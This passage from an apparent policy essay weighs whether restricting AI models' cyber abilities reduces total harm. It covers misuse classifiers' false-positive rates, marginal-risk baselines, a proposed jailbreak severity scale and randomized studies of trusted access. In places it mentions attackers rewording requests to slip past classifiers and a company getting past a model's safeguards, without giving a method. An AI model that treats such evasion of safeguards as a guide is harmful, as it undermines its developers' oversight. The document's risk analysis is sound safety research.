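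The number of requests also differs from the number of attackers. If one attacker rewords the same question 50 times, that person accounts for half of the malicious requests, and each attempt is another chance to get past the classifier. The records also don't show whether an attacker who stops after a refusal has given up or moved to a downloaded model. If many attackers moved, the number of blocked requests would fall, and the company might wrongly conclude that fewer people were planning attacks.

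Requests also don't all matter equally. Most of the 9,999 legitimate users might only lose a minute looking something up, but one might be a hospital technician trying to remove an intruder. The one malicious request that got through could do more harm than the other 99 would have done together.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests that companies track how accurately they detect misuse and how often they block malicious requests. A company can use those numbers to notice when attackers have learned to evade its classifier, but not to determine whether the world has become safer.

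### What to estimate instead

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the risk from each kind of attack as follows:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They add up the results for all kinds of attack, then subtract the harm they would expect without AI. An analyst could judge a restriction by calculating this total with and without it. As in the break-even example, the total with the restriction would have to allow for slower defenders.

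| What to estimate | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift over the best substitute | Give similar people either the restricted model or the best alternative | Alternatives keep improving |
| Share of attackers without a substitute | Examine attackers' tools, and record what testers do after a refusal | Real attackers who give up leave few traces |
| Change in defenders' time to detect intrusions and patch flaws | Compare similar teams with and without access | Teams with access may have more staff |
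| Who bears the change | Report results by size and type of organisation | Small organisations keep fewer records |
| Severe, rare outcomes | Model specific scenarios and ask experts for ranges | There are few or no past cases to check against |

Researchers often don't compare a model with what an attacker could use instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that uplift studies typically compare a model with internet searches. That comparison was reasonable when few people had a capable model, but an attacker whom Claude refuses today is more likely to try DeepSeek than a search engine.

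Delays in patching are easier to convert into risk. If attackers find and exploit a flaw at a steady rate, leaving it open for 12 days instead of 10 gives them about 20% more opportunities. The analyst also needs to know whose flaws stay open longer. A restriction that saves one bank $10 million and costs 50 clinics $100,000 each lowers total losses by $5 million, but it might force some of the clinics to close.

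### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The best-known method for this kind of comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk these models add to what people already face from hosted models and older technology. Their method has six steps:

- identify the threat and the likely attackers
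- describe the risk that exists without open-weight models
- describe the existing defences
- look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk
- consider how easily defenders could respond, including with AI
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Researchers disagreed about open-weight models partly because they had examined different steps. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated vulnerability detection to be low. Anyone repeating that assessment now would have to consider much stronger models and the attacks of autumn 2026.

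The fifth step partly accounts for defenders, but Kapoor and colleagues' favourable conclusion about vulnerability detection assumes that defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools. Restricting hosted models could make that assumption false for every defender who doesn't qualify for trusted access. The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count the downsides of not releasing a model, so it cannot settle whether to restrict one.

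Later critics have mostly questioned the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company making this comparison might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge their rivals' models and safeguards accurately. They also argue that an aircraft manufacturer would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had caused more deaths.

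Small increases can also accumulate. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every release looks minor, but 15 releases double the risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore asks developers to say whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or the riskiest models already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that they should give the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

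A company can compare a new model with today's models to see whether restricting one more model would prevent much harm now. Comparing with a world without modern AI instead shows how much risk AI has added altogether, and whether governments need to act on all models together. A company that makes only the first comparison can judge each release correctly while the overall risk becomes unacceptable.

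### Scoring jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale that applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft of the rules for its four scores (capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability). The draft lowers the capability score if a jailbreak produces many wrong answers that only an expert could sort out. A technique that works on just one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. Anthropic called this an early draft and does not seem to have published a revised version.

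Adding the scores is crude, because an easy, well-known jailbreak that gives attackers little help could score as high as an obscure one that helps them a lot, though reviewers could then raise the level of the more dangerous one.

None of the four scores covers losses to defenders. Amazon's technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards would score at or near zero, for example, but the classifier that blocks it also flags more harmless coding. Anthropic wants to use the scale to decide how strongly to respond to a jailbreak, so it also needs to estimate how much each response would harm defenders. It could run a proposed classifier on stored traffic before switching it on, then have reviewers check how many of the additional requests it would block came from routine programming or security work.

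### Quantitative models of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm itself in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. For each one they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it.

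Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios. The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 raised risk in seven of them. However, in the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the language models, some of them more than ten times as large.

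Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method is still useful because it separates a disagreement into parts. Two experts who disagree about total risk may agree about the chance that an attack succeeds and differ only about how many new attackers AI will attract. Researchers can then investigate that specific question.

Anterola and colleagues built a similar model that also distinguishes kinds of access. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Most of the model's other values are their own assumptions. With those values, the added harm would stay below $1 billion a year only if a trusted access programme cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under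 public release.

That figure implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. But Anterola and colleagues set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, so they calculate gross harm, not net. If public access also helped defenders reduce total losses by about 12%, from $567 billion to $500 billion, that would offset the added harm. Nobody knows whether defenders could achieve that, and part of the $500 billion is their own spending on security. But the omitted benefit could plausibly be as large as the estimated harm.

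Some mathematical models include defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws like customers in a queue, which grows as people discover flaws and shrinks as defenders patch them. In its example, the expected attack surface (a measure of how exposed the system is) rises from 42% when neither side uses AI to 81% when only attackers do. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that AI helps defenders both find and patch flaws faster, and estimates how many exploits accumulate over time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) estimates how long a system stays compromised, given how much each side invests.

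These models have the right structure for judging a restriction, because an analyst can slow the defenders in the model and see how attacks change. But their numbers are illustrative, and the *Defensive Sufficiency* paper states that its values don't come from data on real attacks. Other models use estimates of actual losses but leave out what AI does for defenders. Records from access programmes could provide some of the missing patching rates.

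### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers mostly set capability thresholds instead of estimating harm, and add safeguards when a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, for instance, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to help with major attacks that would cause additional harm "at severe scale". Anthropic dropped the separate cyber category from its framework in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

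The Frontier Model Forum says companies prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these thresholds often neglect outside circumstances, such as who is attacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

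The Forum reports that only some of the frameworks discuss how a model affects defenders. This is a serious omission for hacking, because defenders would particularly want a model that crosses the threshold by finding flaws unusually well. A company can use a threshold to decide when to consider new safeguards, but it still has to work out whether a particular safeguard would reduce total harm.

Irregular's framework for refusals takes defenders into account, but it rates individual requests and doesn't estimate how many breaches a refusal policy would prevent or cause.

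### Studies that could measure the effect

Trusted access programmes are a good way to measure what defenders gain from access. When more qualified organisations apply than a company can admit at once, it could choose the order by lottery. One group might start in January, another in April and a third in July. Researchers would compare how quickly each group repaired serious flaws and contained intruders before and after it got access. Because the order was random, organisations with large security teams would be no more likely than others to get access early. A new model or a wave of attacks in April would affect all three groups, so researchers could separate its effect from that of access.

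Organisations still waiting could use any other model, as they would if the restriction continued. If one of them has an intruder in its network, the company should admit it immediately, but researchers should still count it in the waiting group. Otherwise the waiting group would seem safer than it was.

The number of breaches matters most, but it is hard to study because serious breaches are rare. Suppose a study gives half of 2,000 organisations access, and 5% of those without it suffer a serious breach within six months. If access reduced that rate to 4%, the study would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It would need roughly 6,700 organisations in each group to have a four-in-five chance. Researchers could detect an effect on repair times much sooner, because each organisation repairs many flaws. To study breaches, they could combine data from several programmes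 over several years.

Giving one organisation access can also change the risk to others. If a software company with access repairs its product, customers still waiting for access become safer too, and the study would underestimate the benefit. The study would overestimate the benefit if attackers avoided the better-protected organisations and attacked the others instead. Researchers could reduce both problems by giving access to whole regions or industries at random and counting breaches among all the organisations there, including those that never applied.

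Measuring the effect on attackers requires a different experiment. Researchers could ask people with various levels of skill to break into a simulated network, and pay them for succeeding. Everyone would begin with the restricted model, but it would soon start refusing requests from a randomly chosen half. Those participants could then use any other model or tool, unlike the red-teamers whom companies pay to break one particular system.

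If 60 out of 100 people succeeded with the model and 48 out of 100 succeeded after being refused, the restriction would have prevented a fifth of the successes. That result would already account for people who switched to a substitute, so researchers would not have to estimate separately how many attackers lack one. However, volunteers may give up sooner than criminals, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment whenever a much better open-weight model appeared. In biology, they would have to replace dangerous work with harmless tasks, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial.

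Companies could begin with a cheaper study of their own blocks. Independent reviewers could contact the users behind a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests and ask whether they were doing legitimate work, how long the block delayed them and what they used instead. Some users would lie or not reply, but companies would still learn more about losses to defenders from the honest replies than from the total number of blocks.

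### Whether total risk is too uncertain to calculate

Many people would reply that nobody can estimate this well enough, so governments and companies should follow clear rules or be cautious. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating how likely they are. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis works poorly in such situations and for harms that are hard to quantify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as an open question whether developing AI for defence improves security overall.

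Clear rules have advantages. Anterola and colleagues propose adding safeguards once a model can reliably complete an entire 32-step attack on a simulated company network at least some of the time. Outsiders can check this, and the researchers say the rule would stand even if their dollar estimates were wrong. A fixed test is also harder to manipulate than an uncertain estimate, which a company under commercial pressure can adjust until it supports the release it already wants.

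But a company that follows a rule still relies on an estimate of harm, even if it never writes one down. The classifier in the opening example blocks 101 legitimate requests for every malicious one. A company that uses it to reduce total harm is assuming that the average malicious request it blocks would do at least 101 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate request does. A company that removes it for the same reason is assuming that the malicious request would do less than 101 times as much.

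Precaution is also not enough to decide between two choices when both could lead to a disaster. For example, a rule to block virology requests whenever there is doubt assumes that delaying a vaccine is less dangerous than helping an attacker.

The estimates also don't have to be precise. Comparing two options is often easier than measuring the risk of either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, a method from climate planning that tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best guess.

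For example, suppose experts estimate that 10% to 30% of attack attempts come from people without a substitute, that a restriction would stop 80% of those, and that slower patching would make the remaining attempts 2% to 6% more likely to succeed. The break-even formula gives fewer successful attacks everywhere in those ranges, so for ordinary attacks the experts can recommend the restriction without agreeing on exact values. If slower patching might instead raise the success rate by 15%, the restriction could do net harm when few attackers lack a substitute, and the experts should then measure patching delays next.

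For rare catastrophes, the plausible ranges may be too wide for this method to favour either option, and a fixed rule may be the best available choice. The people who write the rule can still state what they assume about attackers and defenders.
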